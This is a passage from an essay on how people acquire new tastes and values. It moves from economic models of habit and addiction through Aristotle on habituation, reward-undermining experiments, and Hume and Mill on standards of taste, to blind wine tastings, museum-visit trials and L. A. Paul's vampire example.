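Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, repeated the $100 offer at Berkeley and followed students for longer. They recruited 120 people who did not exercise regularly. Afterwards, those who had received the offer went to the gym 0.188 more times a week than the others, or about one extra visit every five weeks, and most of that gain disappeared over the winter break. Neither gym trial found that payment put people off exercise in the long run, an effect some psychologists would expect.

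Acland and Levy also asked the students to predict how often they would go after the payments ended. Before the paid month, both groups predicted between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many visits as they later made. After it, both lowered their predictions, but the students who had received the offer lowered theirs by less. Acland and Levy infer that these students had not foreseen the habit and recognised it only once they had it. They attribute this to projection bias, people's tendency to assume that their future tastes will resemble their present ones. The Berkeley trial therefore counts against Becker and Murphy's assumption of foresight, whereas the handwashing experiment gives it some support.

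All these experiments counted presses and visits, which are poor evidence of taste. Someone may wash her hands every evening out of routine without enjoying it any more than she used to.

### Choosing a worldview

Other economists allow values themselves to change. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) model people who adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. When someone considers a new worldview, she evaluates the life that would follow partly by her current values and partly by those she would gain. Bernheim and colleagues call the balance between the two her mindset flexibility.

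If λ is the weight on her current worldview, the value of adopting another one and living by it is

λ × (value by her current worldview) + (1 − λ) × (value by the new one)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man values his evenings of television at 6. Evenings of piano practice would be worth 1 by his present standards and 10 if he came to care about music. If λ is the weight on his present standards, switching to the piano is worth λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 10, so he switches if λ is below 4/9. With λ at 0.3, switching is worth 7.3 and he takes up the piano, but with λ at 0.7 it is worth only 3.7 and he goes on watching television.

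Bernheim and colleagues prove that, in their basic case, a person who holds a mixture of two worldviews moves entirely to one or the other, depending on which side of a tipping point her mixture falls. If λ is high enough, she can remain in a worldview permanently even though another would make her happier by its own standards. In other cases she moves towards a happier worldview in steps, because the last step looks attractive only after she has taken the earlier ones.

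This is closer than Stigler and Becker's model to how people describe a religious conversion or a change of career. But it gives no guidance on what λ should be, and whether anyone can rationally choose values she doesn't yet hold is a separate philosophical puzzle. A cult recruiter could also exploit the calculation, because a flexible person has a strong reason to join if the cult's members are intensely satisfied by its own standards.

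### New values or new names for old ones

Stigler and Becker's assumption of constant tastes would remove Frank Knight's problem of whether to judge the poetry lesson by the girl's old wants or her new ones. If her tastes never changed, there is only one standard for judging whether the lesson made her better off.

However, this requires her to have ranked the appreciation of poetry against everything else in life before she had read a poem. Nobody can observe such a ranking, or directly measure appreciation or music capital. Stigler and Becker granted that their hypothesis "does not permit of direct proof", and asked economists to judge it by its usefulness. They also reworded the music example so that the marginal utility of an hour of listening rises with experience, which describes the same behaviour.

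The idea of capital helps explain tastes that involve a real skill. A trained listener can follow a fugue that a beginner hears as a muddle, and we can test whether she follows it. The idea works less well for the inattentive students in the experiments by Szpunar and colleagues. They came to like sequences of piano notes that they could barely recognise, and it is hard to see what skill they had acquired.

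Moral values fit the model worst. A man who gives up meat because he has come to think that killing animals is wrong believes his old preference was mistaken, though he is no less skilled at enjoying beef. An economist who assumes constant tastes could record a fall in his "meat capital" and predict his shopping correctly, but this would redescribe his new value without explaining it. Stigler and Becker's theory holds that everyone has much the same tastes, and it leaves a large gap because it does not explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. They ended by saying that they would welcome an explanation.

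Stigler and Becker's account of advertising has the same weakness. They rejected Galbraith's claim that advertising creates desires. In their model, an advertisement makes people believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that a product will give them more of what they already want, which lowers its perceived price. A false advertisement can therefore raise demand in the same way as a true one. The model may be enough to predict sales, but anyone judging whether a firm wronged its customers also needs to know whether the advertisement was true.

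### Foresight and legitimacy

In Becker and Murphy's model, an addict follows a plan, knowing how today's consumption will affect him. Stigler and Becker concluded that a heroin user who accurately foresees the drug's effects would be worse off if someone stopped him. Foresight does matter somewhat, as it did for the woman who set out to enjoy opera.

But Becker and Murphy require only that a rational person plan consistently. He may discount the future as heavily as he likes, or even ignore it. They themselves asked whether such a person should count as rational. Their best evidence of foresight was an estimate that cigarette consumption per head had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking. This suggests that many smokers care about distant harm, and that many had earlier made their plans without knowing the facts.

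Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because something like a divorce or a death has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier without the drug. This may be true of some drinkers, but it doesn't fit a contented teenager who starts smoking to impress her friends and regrets it at thirty. Becker and Murphy compared smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term costs, an explanation that leaves no separate place for second-order desires.

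Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, accepts the theory as a contribution to the study of rational choice but rejects it both as an explanation of real addiction and as a way to assess whether addiction leaves people worse off. The second criticism matters more here, because a model that assumes every habit carries out the person's own best plan cannot provide evidence that the habit was good for them.

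Foresight isn't necessary for legitimacy either. The Berkeley students apparently did not foresee that a month of paid visits would change how often they went to the gym. This doesn't seem to have wronged them, since they knew what the researchers were paying them to do and could stop at any time.

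## Aristotle on habituation and learning to be virtuous

The experiments on handwashing and exercise measured only what people did, but the Greek philosopher Aristotle thought it mattered more whether people cared about what they did. He thought a person has a good character only if she enjoys acting well, so raising a child has to include changing what the child enjoys. His method was habituation, which means repeatedly acting in a certain way until one becomes disposed to act and feel that way.

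In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that nobody is born with virtues such as justice and courage. We have sight before we use it, but we acquire virtues by practicing them, just as we learn to build or play the lyre. So "we become just by doing just acts". A stone falls by nature and can't be trained to rise, even if someone throws it up ten thousand times. People can develop either virtues or vices through habit, just as practice makes both good and bad lyre players.

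A person can do just acts without being just. Aristotle sets three conditions for acting as a virtuous person does.

1. She knows what she is doing.
2. She chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
3. She acts from a firm and settled character.

A man who repays a loan only because his creditor is watching fails the second condition. If he repays one loan gladly but dodges the next, he fails the third. Aristotle treated pleasure as the sign of whether someone has a virtue. A temperate man is happy to skip the third glass of wine. Another man who skips it but has to fight his desire for it behaves just as well, but his tastes have not changed. He may be proud of winning, but Staysa (2023) points out in *Aristotle's Political Science and the Training in Pleasures and Pains* that this isn't the pleasure of temperance, because a temperate man has no such fight.

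### How a learner can start

Aristotle himself raised the first puzzle about habituation, in the fourth chapter of Book II. People are supposed to become just by doing just acts, so they must do such acts before they are just. But anyone who does just acts seems to be just already, as anyone who writes correct Greek seems to know grammar.

Aristotle considered the objection that people must already be just in order to do just acts. He answered that a boy may write a correct sentence by luck, or because someone told him what to write. In the same way, a girl who shares her sweets because her father told her to has done what a just person would do, but not yet in the way a just person does it. So she can start practising justice before she has the virtue, just as an eight-year-old piano pupil can play a correct scale because his teacher has told him which keys to press.

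This explains how a learner can begin, but not how repetition gets her to the second condition. In *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, Curzer (2002) finds it easy enough to see how practice makes people act reliably, but much harder to see how they learn to recognise which acts are virtuous and come to want them for their own sake.

In *Aristotle and the necessity of habituation*, Hampson (2021) instead reads the chapter as a reply to someone who thinks that virtue consists only of virtuous acts, which would make practice unnecessary. She also denies, in *The learner's motivation and the structure of habituation in Aristotle*, that a learner must already act from virtuous motives to acquire them. If she is right, the piano pupil's two years of grudging practice could have been real training.

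### Pleasure or shame

Many scholars start from Burnyeat's (1980) account in *Aristotle on Learning to be Good*. A girl may hear that sharing is noble and believe it without taking it to heart. According to Burnyeat, she has learned it only when she values sharing for itself and therefore enjoys it, which takes practice. An adult tells her which acts are just and makes sure she does them, and by doing them she finds out that the adult was right. Burnyeat compared this to skiing, which people also have to try before they can enjoy it.

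Curzer objects that virtuous acts, such as paying a large debt, punishing one's own child or listening politely to a bore, are often unpleasant even for virtuous people. Learners find them harder to enjoy, since a man who loves money too much will not enjoy giving it away. Aristotle admitted that courage is painful. He compared the brave man to a boxer, who enjoys winning but not being punched, and Staysa takes this to mean that pain obscures the pleasure of a noble end. This gives Burnyeat only a little support, because a soldier may endure the pain and still fail to save the city.

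Burnyeat's account is also circular. He means pleasure in an act because it is noble, and only someone who already values what is noble can feel that pleasure, so it can't be what first teaches her to value it. Staysa reports that the philosopher Marta Jimenez makes the same objection. The comparison with skiing doesn't solve the problem, because most people enjoy skiing once they are good at it, whereas a miser can become very good at repaying loans and still hate every payment.

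Curzer thinks pain drives moral progress instead. On his account, people at first behave well because they fear punishment. Later they feel ashamed of acting badly even when nobody would punish them, and shame teaches them which acts are wrong. Someone who knows what is right but gives in to temptation regrets it, and regret gradually changes what he does and then what he feels. A teacher's explanation of why the right acts are right is useful only after that.

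This is a believable account of how a boy stops stealing, but it explains less well how he comes to enjoy being honest, which is the sign of virtue Aristotle looked for. It may be circular too, because a boy who feels ashamed of a mean act, and not just afraid of his father, already cares about something besides the punishment. Curzer says the boy has internalised the punishment, but this mostly names the change without explaining it. Burnyeat's account works best for activities like the piano, where pleasure tends to follow skill, and Curzer's for duties that stay unpleasant.

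### Peters's paradox

The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters raised a second puzzle in the 1970s. Parents drill children in good behaviour before the children can weigh reasons, yet hope they will become adults who think for themselves, even about what their parents taught them. Peters asked how a child gets into "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, calls this a dilemma for any broadly Aristotelian view rather than a contradiction, because Aristotle never explained in detail how habituation can lead to autonomy.

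Vigani (2024), in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, argues that the alleged paradox rests on a misreading of Aristotle, in which habituation is mindless drill that parents finish before they start to reason with the child. Aristotle said that the part of the soul that desires can listen to reason, as a child listens to its father. He also thought that habituation continues into adult life and needs teachers, who would be unnecessary if it were mere repetition.

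Vigani's main example is teaching a child to say "please" and "thank you". Parents say the words themselves, and the child copies them. When she starts to talk, they repeat her request with "please" added. Later they ask "What do you say?", and later still they raise an eyebrow or wait. Each hint leaves the child to work out what she forgot, without a lecture on respect. Vigani thinks this also trains her attention. Expert cricket batters can tell a good deal about where a ball will bounce before it leaves the bowler's hand, because they have learned what to watch. Similarly, a parent who waits for a "thank you" turns the child's attention back to the person who handed her the toy.

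Vigani makes a good case that habit and judgement can grow together. But the child in her example learns to judge when thanks are due, which is different from asking whether her family's customs are good. A boy whose family expects him to bow to his social superiors could learn from the same kind of hints to judge precisely how low to bow. Peters worried about whether such a boy would ever ask if he should bow at all. He thought this was ultimately a question for developmental psychology, and one example of good parenting can't settle it.

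### Why music came first

Both Plato and Aristotle wanted to train children's feelings before their reasoning, and both relied on music to do it. In *The Republic*, Plato calls musical training "a more potent instrument than any other" because rhythm and harmony reach deep into the soul. He says a boy with the right training will love what is good and hate what is bad before he can say why, and will greet reason as an old friend when he is old enough to use it. This is an early answer to Peters, though Plato assumes that the boy's reasoning will support what he was trained to feel.

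In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that virtue consists in "rejoicing and loving and hating aright", so children need practice in having the right feelings. He thinks that melodies and rhythms contain likenesses of anger, gentleness and courage, and that listeners come to feel what they hear. He says that the Dorian mode, one of the Greek scales, makes people calm and steady, and that the Phrygian makes them ecstatic. In his view, someone who gets used to enjoying the likeness of a good character is not far from enjoying good character itself.

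Plato thought stories, words and dancing shaped character along with tunes, while Aristotle thought melody and rhythm alone could do so. Brüllmann (2013), in *Music Builds Character*, traces the difference to Aristotle's idea of virtue. Aristotle thought that feeling the right way is part of acting well, so a child who feels steady while she listens to music is already practising part of a virtue. If feelings only helped or hindered good conduct, music could at most encourage it.

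Aristotle also wanted children to sing and play instruments, because he thought people who have never performed are seldom good judges of those who do. He thought their training should stop well short of professional skill, once they can enjoy noble melodies and not only the kind of music that pleases even some animals. He wrote that learning "is accompanied with pain", but he thought music suits the young because it is naturally sweet, and they won't willingly put up with anything that isn't.

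Aristotle's evidence that music changes people is that their mood changes while they listen, which doesn't show that their character changes too. To connect the two, he argued that anyone who enjoys a statue for its beauty will also enjoy the sight of the person it portrays, and that enjoying music that resembles a virtue similarly leads people to enjoy the virtue. But a coward can love military marches all his life and remain a coward. The experiments on repeated exposure don't support Aristotle's argument, since they show people coming to like the music they hear, not the virtues it is supposed to resemble.

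### Rewards that spoil an interest

Parents often reward practice with sweets or stickers. This could defeat the purpose if the child never comes to practise for its own sake. In 1973, the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested the effect of rewards on 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing. Others got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and a third group got nothing. A week or two later, the psychologists put the pens out during free play. The children who had been promised the certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 18% for those who got it as a surprise and 17% for those who got nothing.

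The surprise certificate did no harm, so the harm came from expecting a reward rather than from receiving one. Lepper and his colleagues thought that a child who draws to get a certificate comes to see drawing as something she does for certificates. In Aristotle's terms, she has stopped choosing it for its own sake.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. They looked at how much people kept doing an activity when free to choose, and how interesting they said it was. The table shows how rewarded people differed from unrewarded people, in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

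| Reward given for | Free-choice activity | Reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Doing it well | −0.28 | no significant drop |

Rewards changed what people did more than what they said they enjoyed, so the damage to their tastes may be smaller than the drawing experiment suggests. Praise raised both measures, though it tended to help children less than students. That matters for Vigani, who wants parents to use quiet praise instead of prizes because they can then tell a child she has done well without trying to control her.

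Critics thought that Deci and his colleagues had overstated the undermining effect. In their own 1994 meta-analysis, Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded that it was minimal and hardly mattered for schools. They and Robert Eisenberger answered the 1999 paper with two new analyses, while Lepper, who had helped to discover the effect, warned about the risks of pooling such different studies. In *The undermining effect is a reality after all* (1999), Deci, Ryan and Koestner accepted Lepper's warning but rejected the new analyses. They said that one of the analyses relied on a confusion between feeling in control of an outcome and feeling that one acts of one's own accord. Lehtivuori's *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (2023) still described the debate as unresolved.

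Payment didn't put people off exercise in the gym experiments, but most of them had little interest in it to begin with, whereas Lepper's children already loved to draw. Bardach and a co-author (2025) argue that rewards can start someone learning, and that what she learns can then make her curious enough to continue without them. They warn that once she is curious, further rewards may get in the way. If so, the piano pupil's parents could reasonably have bribed him at eight, but paying him at fifteen would be a mistake.

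This evidence doesn't refute Aristotle, who recommended practice, not prizes. It does count against steering a child with treats long after she has begun to enjoy what she is doing. The experiments are also a poor match for an upbringing, because most lasted hours or weeks and used puzzles or pens, and none tested shame.

### Conditioning and bad upbringings

In conditioning, a trainer ties a response to a signal or a reward, and the learner doesn't have to understand anything about what she does. A dog can learn to sit for biscuits without understanding why it should sit. Habituation is supposed to be different, but the difference is hard to see in the method. Much like the parents in Vigani's account, behaviour therapists start with full prompts and gradually make them fainter, a technique they call fading.

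The difference between conditioning and learning shows more clearly in what the learner can do afterwards. As Curzer notes, acting virtuously means repeatedly doing the right thing, which is not the same as repeatedly doing one thing. A child who has only been conditioned will say "thank you" whenever someone hands her something, even if it is her own toy and that person has just broken it, while a child who has learned what thanks are for will hesitate. Similarly, some of the families in West Bengal may have washed at dinnertime because of the dispenser, while others had come to care about germs. Only the second group would look for soap in a house without a dispenser.

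By this standard, a bad upbringing can be habituation in the full sense. For example, a boy might grow up among bandits he admires, who praise him when he is ruthless, laugh when he shows pity, and sing about famous raids. By twenty he robs travellers knowingly, for its own sake, and from a settled character, and he is ashamed of the one he let go. He is also flexible and perceptive, and quickly spots a frightened merchant. He would meet all three of Aristotle's conditions, although what he does is wicked.

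Aristotle said that the same kind of practice makes people just or unjust, and he relied on a separate account of what is good for human beings to tell the two apart. Burnyeat needs such an account too. He says that a learner discovers by practice that what her elders told her is true, but the bandit's son would say the same about robbery. The lonely student in the cult also has people to copy, praise when he conforms, shame when he doesn't, and pleasure in the rituals, and his certainty is no better as evidence than that of the bandit's son.

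In the *Politics*, Aristotle went further and wrote that "the citizen should be molded to suit the form of government". He added that citizens belong to the state and not to themselves, which leaves a child little claim of her own against the people who shape her. An oligarchy that followed his advice would raise citizens who were content with oligarchy. Someone who doesn't share Aristotle's confidence about the human good can still ask whether the training left a person able to question that training. Vigani's parents, who expect to discuss respect and gratitude with their daughter when she is older, do better by this test than a recruiter who keeps the student away from everyone who might disagree.

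## Trained taste and the standard set by good judges

The bandit's son was thoroughly trained and acquired wicked tastes, so training alone does not make a taste better. Someone who thinks a pupil's new love of string quartets is an improvement needs a standard for comparing it with what she liked before. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume looked for this standard in the judgement of good critics.

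Hume thought that beauty exists only in the perceiver's mind. This seems to imply that all tastes are equally good, because a feeling, unlike a belief, refers to nothing outside itself and so can't be mistaken. But he thought that people stop believing this when they compare writers of very different merit. He said that ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, as Milton's equal was like saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He thought it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan as Joseph Addison's equal, which is awkward for him because many critics now prefer Bunyan.

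### The key in the wine cask

Hume explained good taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen try wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

The kinsmen noticed something that was really in the wine, though their pleasure in it was no more correct than anyone else's. Hume called this ability delicacy, and thought they would have had it even if nobody had emptied the cask, though it would have been harder to prove. Delicacy is one of his five marks of a good critic.

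1. Delicacy: she notices small qualities, even when they are mixed with many others.
2. Practice: a beginner can say at most that the whole thing is beautiful or ugly, while a practised critic can judge each part.
3. Comparison: someone who has met nothing better will admire a crude painting or a vulgar ballad.
4. Freedom from prejudice: she takes up the point of view of the audience the work was meant for, and forgets whether she likes the author.
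5. Good sense: she grasps how the parts fit together and whether the work achieves its purpose.

Few people have all five qualities Hume required of a critic, and he held that the "joint verdict" of those who do is the true standard of taste. He did not expect them to agree about everything. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being at fault at any age. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further and argues that the joint verdict is the standard because it includes these blameless differences, not because the critics converge. Either way, by Hume's standard, a teacher does not improve a pupil's taste merely by turning a love of comedy into a love of tragedy, though she may improve it by teaching the pupil to notice how a comedy is put together.

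### The charge of circularity

Many philosophers have objected that Hume defines good art as what good critics approve, and good critics as people who approve good art. Windsor (2023) reviews the replies in *Not Circular*. Peter Kivy pointed out that we can recognise good sense and freedom from prejudice without knowing which works are good. He thought we could recognise delicacy this way too, because people who feel keenly in life probably also do so in art. Windsor doubts this, since Hume recommended a delicate taste as a remedy for people whose passions were too delicate, and they would have little need for the remedy if they already had such taste.

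Jeffrey Wieand replied that the circle affects only how we find the critics. Their verdicts might settle what is beautiful even if nobody could identify the critics, but a teacher could not use such a standard. James Noxon accepted the circle as a description of history, in which works survive because devoted people admire them, and people become known as connoisseurs by appreciating those works. That is probably true, but a clique could preserve its favourite works in the same way.

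Windsor's own answer relies on the test of time. Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in the Paris and London of Hume's day. From works that last like Homer's, people can draw rough rules about merits and faults, then use the rules to test each other. Windsor imagines two visitors arguing about Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's far hand is too big. The other agrees that this is a fault in an Italian baroque painting and admits that she missed it. The rule shows that the first visitor noticed a real fault, just as the key found in the barrel vindicates the tasters in Hume's wine story.

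This removes the circularity from the definition, but the test of time is less independent than it looks. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the seventeenth century and recovered in the twentieth, partly because of one critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor replies that only wide and lasting approval matters, whatever started it. But repeated exposure produces some liking by itself, as Cutting argued about the Impressionists. Schools have taught Homer for most of the last 2,500 years, so his lasting approval may partly reflect that exposure.

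Windsor concedes that Hume relies too heavily on "universal" feelings, and suggests separate standards for separate artistic worlds. A teacher could then claim that her pupil has become a better judge of jazz, though not that jazz lovers have better taste than opera lovers.

### Why care what ideal critics enjoy?

The American philosopher Jerrold Levinson thought Hume faced a harder problem than circularity. In a 2002 paper he asked why someone who is not an ideal critic, and is content with what she enjoys, should care what ideal critics enjoy. A woman who loves pop songs may well believe that trained listeners prefer Schubert's quartets and still ask why that should matter to her, since she isn't a trained listener.

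Levinson's answer starts with masterpieces, works that have pleased people across many generations and cultures. Such works can probably give unusually rewarding experiences. Ideal critics are the people who can appreciate them fully, so they are good guides to other works that offer similar rewards. Because these critics have also known simpler pleasures, their preferences are evidence that the woman would find the quartets more worth hearing than her pop songs if she learned to follow them.

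This gives her a reason to try, but it is a prediction about her and may be wrong. She also has to weigh the possible gain against years of effort and what she might lose. Hume admitted that "a great inferiority of beauty gives pain" to someone used to the best, so she may wince at songs she used to love.

Levinson later also worried that if everyone tried to become an ideal critic, people might give up the personal tastes that make them different from each other. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* argues that his solutions to this problem fail, but that the problem may not be genuine. Hume's account gives some reason to think it isn't, since his ideal critics would still disagree about Ovid and Tacitus.

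### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill had used a similar test in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he argued that some pleasures are better in kind, not just longer or stronger. To decide which of two pleasures is better, he proposed asking people who know both. The higher pleasure is the one that nearly all of them would keep even if it brought more discontent, and would not swap for any amount of the other. Mill thought they would choose pleasures that use the mind. He wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only his own side of the question.

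One objection is that training biases the judges. A woman who has spent ten years learning Greek has a strong motive to believe that the years were worth it, and most of her friends may be classicists. She may also have lost the ability to enjoy the fool's pleasures, in which case she can only compare Greek with her memory of them. The panel also excludes people who gave up Greek after a year.

Mill considered people who had known the higher pleasures and drifted to the lower ones. He said they had lost the capacity for the higher through neglect, so he did not count them against his view. But people can also lose the capacity for simple pleasures, and he did not discount the scholar's judgment on that ground.

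The lonely student who joined the cult has also known two ways of life, and he and his companions firmly prefer the second. Mill's best reply is that people who have left the cult also know both, and many of them disagree. This reply works as long as members are free to leave and someone asks them afterwards. By the same rule, Mill should have considered the views of people who learned the violin and then gave it up.

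### Bourdieu and the marks of class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought the judges' bias came from their social position. *Distinction* (1979) used surveys of about 1,200 French people in the 1960s, which found that university teachers often liked Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers preferred *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that refined taste marks people as belonging to a higher class and makes their privileges look like personal merit. He called the knowledge and habits behind it cultural capital, by which he meant a social advantage rather than the economists' stock of listening skill.

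In his view, children get this capital early, from their families, and schools then reward those who already have it. He wrote that a school "demands of everyone alike that they have what it does not give". Kisida, Greene and Bowen (2014) review the research that followed in *Creating Cultural Consumers*. That research supports his view that parents pass cultural capital on, and that children from richer and better-educated families visit museums more. The evidence is mixed on whether other children can catch up later. The American sociologist Paul DiMaggio thought they could, and that poorer children might gain most from it.

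High-status taste in America also seems to have changed. Richard Peterson and Roger Kern compared surveys from 1982 and 1992 and found that people who loved opera and classical music had come to like more kinds of popular music. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that elites define themselves by despising popular taste, although broad taste may itself have become a mark of status.

Even if Bourdieu was right about who has refined taste, that taste may still respond to something real. Reading also marked class for centuries, but it was a genuine skill. Evidence that connoisseurs enjoy the label rather than the thing itself would do more damage to the case for trained taste. Wine is a convenient test because an experimenter can hide the label.

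### Blind wine tastings

Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, analysed 6,175 ratings by 506 people at 17 American tastings. The wines cost from $1.65 to $150 a bottle, and neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew which was which. Tasters rated each wine from 1 (bad) to 4 (great). About 12% of them had some training, such as a sommelier course. These are the average ratings that the researchers' equations predict:

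| Price of bottle | Untrained tasters | Trained tasters |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.23 | 2.10 |
| $26 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| $100 | 2.12 | 2.30 |

On a 100-point scale, untrained tasters rate a wine that costs ten times as much about 4 points lower, while trained tasters rate it about 7 points higher. The result for trained tasters is shaky because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

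Trained tasters liked wines under about $26 less than other people did, and most of the wines cost far less. If training caused this difference, it made them enjoy expensive wines a little more and the wines people usually drink a little less. But Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether training had changed these people's tastes or people with unusual palates had chosen to train.

They also describe experiments by Roman Weil, who gave people three glasses of wine, two of them from the same bottle. When the third came from a vintage that a famous critic had rated very differently, 41% of people picked it out, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Those who could tell the vintages apart were about as likely to prefer the bad one as the good one. In another experiment, Hilke Plassmann and her colleagues served the same wine at different prices. People enjoyed it more when they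 thought it was expensive, and brain scans were consistent with their reports. The higher price gave them real pleasure but didn't help them notice anything in the wine.

Professional judges do not do very well either. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 judges a year for four years. Each panel tasted 30 wines, three of which came from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for that wine within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave it scores ranging from bronze to gold. Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, compared wine judges with professionals in six other fields, including medicine and weather forecasting. The wine judges were on average much less consistent with themselves and with each other, and Ashton found little support for calling them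 experts.

A wine's origin can be as hard to judge as its quality. Malkiel (2024), in *Tastings at Tea Time*, recalls the 1976 Paris tasting, where French judges ranked Californian wines above some of the great Bordeaux wines. One judge said a celebrated French wine was "definitely California. It has no nose."

Still, the scores show some consistency. Bodington (2017), in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates*, found that judges rated identical wines more alike than chance would predict. About a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two-thirds came within two. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, reported that the correlations between pairs of judges at a Californian competition were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

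Random errors partly cancel when several people judge, which gives some support to Hume's choice of a joint verdict. A summary from UC Davis describes research in which pooling three experts' scores made red wine ratings more consistent, though the gain was less clear for white. Pooling does not correct a prejudice that all the judges share. Bodington cites an experiment in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when they believed the wines were Californian.

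These studies mostly test how people rate a wine's quality, whereas Sancho's kinsmen proved themselves by saying what was in it, so none of the studies quite repeats the test with the key. A judge might detect a trace of cork every time and still waver between a silver and a gold medal. Hodgson did find that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, perhaps because faults are easier to recognise than merits.

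### Children at Crystal Bridges

In 2011 the Crystal Bridges Museum of American Art opened in Bentonville, Arkansas, in a region that had never had a major art museum. Far more schools applied for its free tours than it could take, so researchers assigned the places by lottery. Kisida and colleagues surveyed 10,912 pupils at 123 schools, on average three weeks after the winning groups visited. The visit lasted about half a day. Pupils discussed four or five works in small groups, and the guides encouraged them to find their own interpretations.

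The tour raised pupils' interest in visiting art museums by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile. For a school where 90% of pupils were poor enough to qualify for free or reduced-price lunches, the estimated gain was 0.23 standard deviations. This counts against Bourdieu's view that the family had to come first. Pupils' interest in art in general hardly changed.

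In the first semester, the researchers also gave every pupil in the study, whether or not they had taken a tour, a coupon for free family entry to a special exhibition. Pupils who had taken a tour received 48.8% of the coupons, but they and their families made up 57.8% of the 658 people who used one. Counting only children, about 58 came for every 1,000 coupons given to pupils who had taken a tour, compared with 41 for every 1,000 given to the others.

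These visits are better evidence than questionnaire answers, because someone had to give up an afternoon to make them. But few families came, and parents presumably had a say in whether to go. The statistical test also treated visitors as independent even though families came together, so it overstates how certain the result is. Nobody knows whether the children kept going as adults.

One part of the study comes closer to what Hume meant by delicacy. Greene, Kisida and Bowen (2014) asked pupils to write a short essay about a painting they had not seen before, and those who had toured the museum showed stronger critical thinking. The tour seems to have taught them something about looking, as well as making museums more attractive to them. But they had just practised discussing paintings with a guide, so the essays may partly measure how well they had picked up a way of talking.

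Other studies are less encouraging or less direct. Kisida and colleagues mention a Dutch arts course that had no significant effect on teenagers' attitudes or on how often they took part in cultural activities. Education Next's *Supplemental Study* of school trips to a nearby theatre, the Walton Arts Center, found that each trip pupils reported was associated with a 0.14 standard deviation stronger desire to attend cultural events, but keener pupils may remember more trips.

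In 2019 Bowen and Kisida published a larger trial in Houston, where a lottery gave some of 42 schools extra arts teaching and performances. Pupils' writing scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations, and the share who got into disciplinary trouble fell by 3.6 percentage points. These are good reasons to teach the arts, but they don't show that the pupils' taste improved.

### Finer perception and changed allegiance

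A pupil may come to prefer quartets because she hears more in them, or because she has joined a group of people who admire them. She may not know which, since she will sincerely say she loves the music either way. Her teacher can find out by hiding or swapping the performers' names. If the pupil can point to what differs between two performances without knowing who is playing, she has learned to hear something. If her preference changes whenever the names are swapped, she has changed her allegiance but may not hear any more than she did before.

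Finer perception is a good reason to trust a trained listener's present judgement of quartets over her earlier one, because she still hears the tune she noticed as a beginner and now also hears what the viola is doing. But finer perception is a much weaker reason to think she is better off. A smoker who can tell twenty brands apart blindfold perceives more than he did before his first cigarette, yet hardly anyone would call his taste an improvement. Hume himself thought that a very delicate palate was often a nuisance to its owner and his friends, but that a delicate taste for wit or beauty was always desirable, because it is the source of the finest and most innocent enjoyments. That distinction depends on a view about which things are worth perceiving, which no blind test can supply.

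The test does separate some cases, though, when the thing is worth attending to. The piano pupil can probably hear mistakes at fifteen that he missed at eight, and his teacher can check by playing some mistakes for him. The listener with the music feed may also learn to hear more, but her taste can drift just as far if she doesn't.

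## Deciding to acquire values one does not yet have

A beginner must decide whether to spend years acquiring a taste in music that she can't yet imagine, so she can't compare it with her current taste as a trained listener can. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that the usual way of making such decisions fails.

Paul (2019) introduces the problem in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* with a story about becoming a vampire. Dracula offers to make a woman one of the Undead, and she has a few moments to answer. She has toured castles in Romania and talked to his followers, who all think the choice is easy. A friend who has already accepted admits that drinking blood used to disgust him. He is sure she will be happy too, but says she can understand the value of being a vampire only by becoming one.

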